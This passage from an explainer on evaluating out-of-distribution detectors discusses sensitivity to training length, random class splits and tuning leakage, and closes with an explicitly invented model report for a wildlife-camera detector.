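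These experiments used classifiers, and generative detectors may vary less between seeds, but their AUROC can still depend heavily on the amount of training. Montazeran and Köthe trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored single images by the sizes of their gradients. Between 100 passes through the training data and the end of training, the AUROC against CelebA fell from 0.541 to 0.414, while the AUROC against small ImageNet photographs rose from 0.589 to 0.700. A researcher who chose when to stop training after seeing these results could improve either number.

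The choice of ID and OOD classes adds further variation. Some benchmarks split one dataset's classes at random and average the results over five splits. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) ran 1,000 splits and repeatedly drew five of them to simulate these benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, every method, including the simple baseline, had more than a 15% chance of getting the highest AUPR with OOD as the positive class.

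The results of Shafaei and colleagues suggest that a detector tuned on OOD data also needs testing on an OOD dataset its developers did not use for tuning. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examined a series of detectors researchers had fitted to OOD datasets and checked only on other images from the same datasets. The reported results improved over the series, but results on OOD datasets left out of the fitting did not.

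### A model report

The following report describes a wildlife-camera detector and results that are both invented. Its developers want it to flag new species at any site, so familiar species at new sites count as in-distribution.

- **Score:** the average LPIPS difference between a photograph and a diffusion model's reconstructions of it at ten noise levels. Higher means more likely to be OOD. The developers fixed the score, its direction and the length of training before scoring any OOD photographs.
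- **Threshold:** the 100th-highest score among 10,000 held-out photographs of familiar species at known sites. The target FPR is 1%, and the threshold stays the same for every test set.
- **Histograms:** one for each test set, with the same bins, a logarithmic vertical axis and a line at the threshold.
- **Results:** the AUROCs compare each OOD set with new photographs of familiar species at known sites. The 95% confidence intervals are for the share flagged.

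| Test photographs | Number | AUROC | Share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar species, known sites | 10,000 | – | 1.1% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Familiar species, new sites | 2,000 | – | 2.6% | 2.0% to 3.4% |
| New species, known sites | 1,000 | 0.95 | 50% | 47% to 53% |
| New species, new sites | 1,000 | 0.97 | 63% | 60% to 66% |

- **Variation between training runs:** over five runs, each with its own threshold set in the same way, the AUROC for new species at known sites ranged from 0.93 to 0.96. The share flagged ranged from 41% to 56%.
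- **Expected precision at known sites:** 31% if one photograph in 100 shows a new species, 4% if one in 1,000 does, and 0.5% if one in 10,000 does.

The detector flags more of both new and familiar species at new sites than at known sites, so part of the higher AUROC of 0.97 probably comes from the unfamiliar background. If the camera takes 10,000 photographs of familiar species and 10 of new species at known sites each day, its owner can expect about 110 false alarms and five correct detections.
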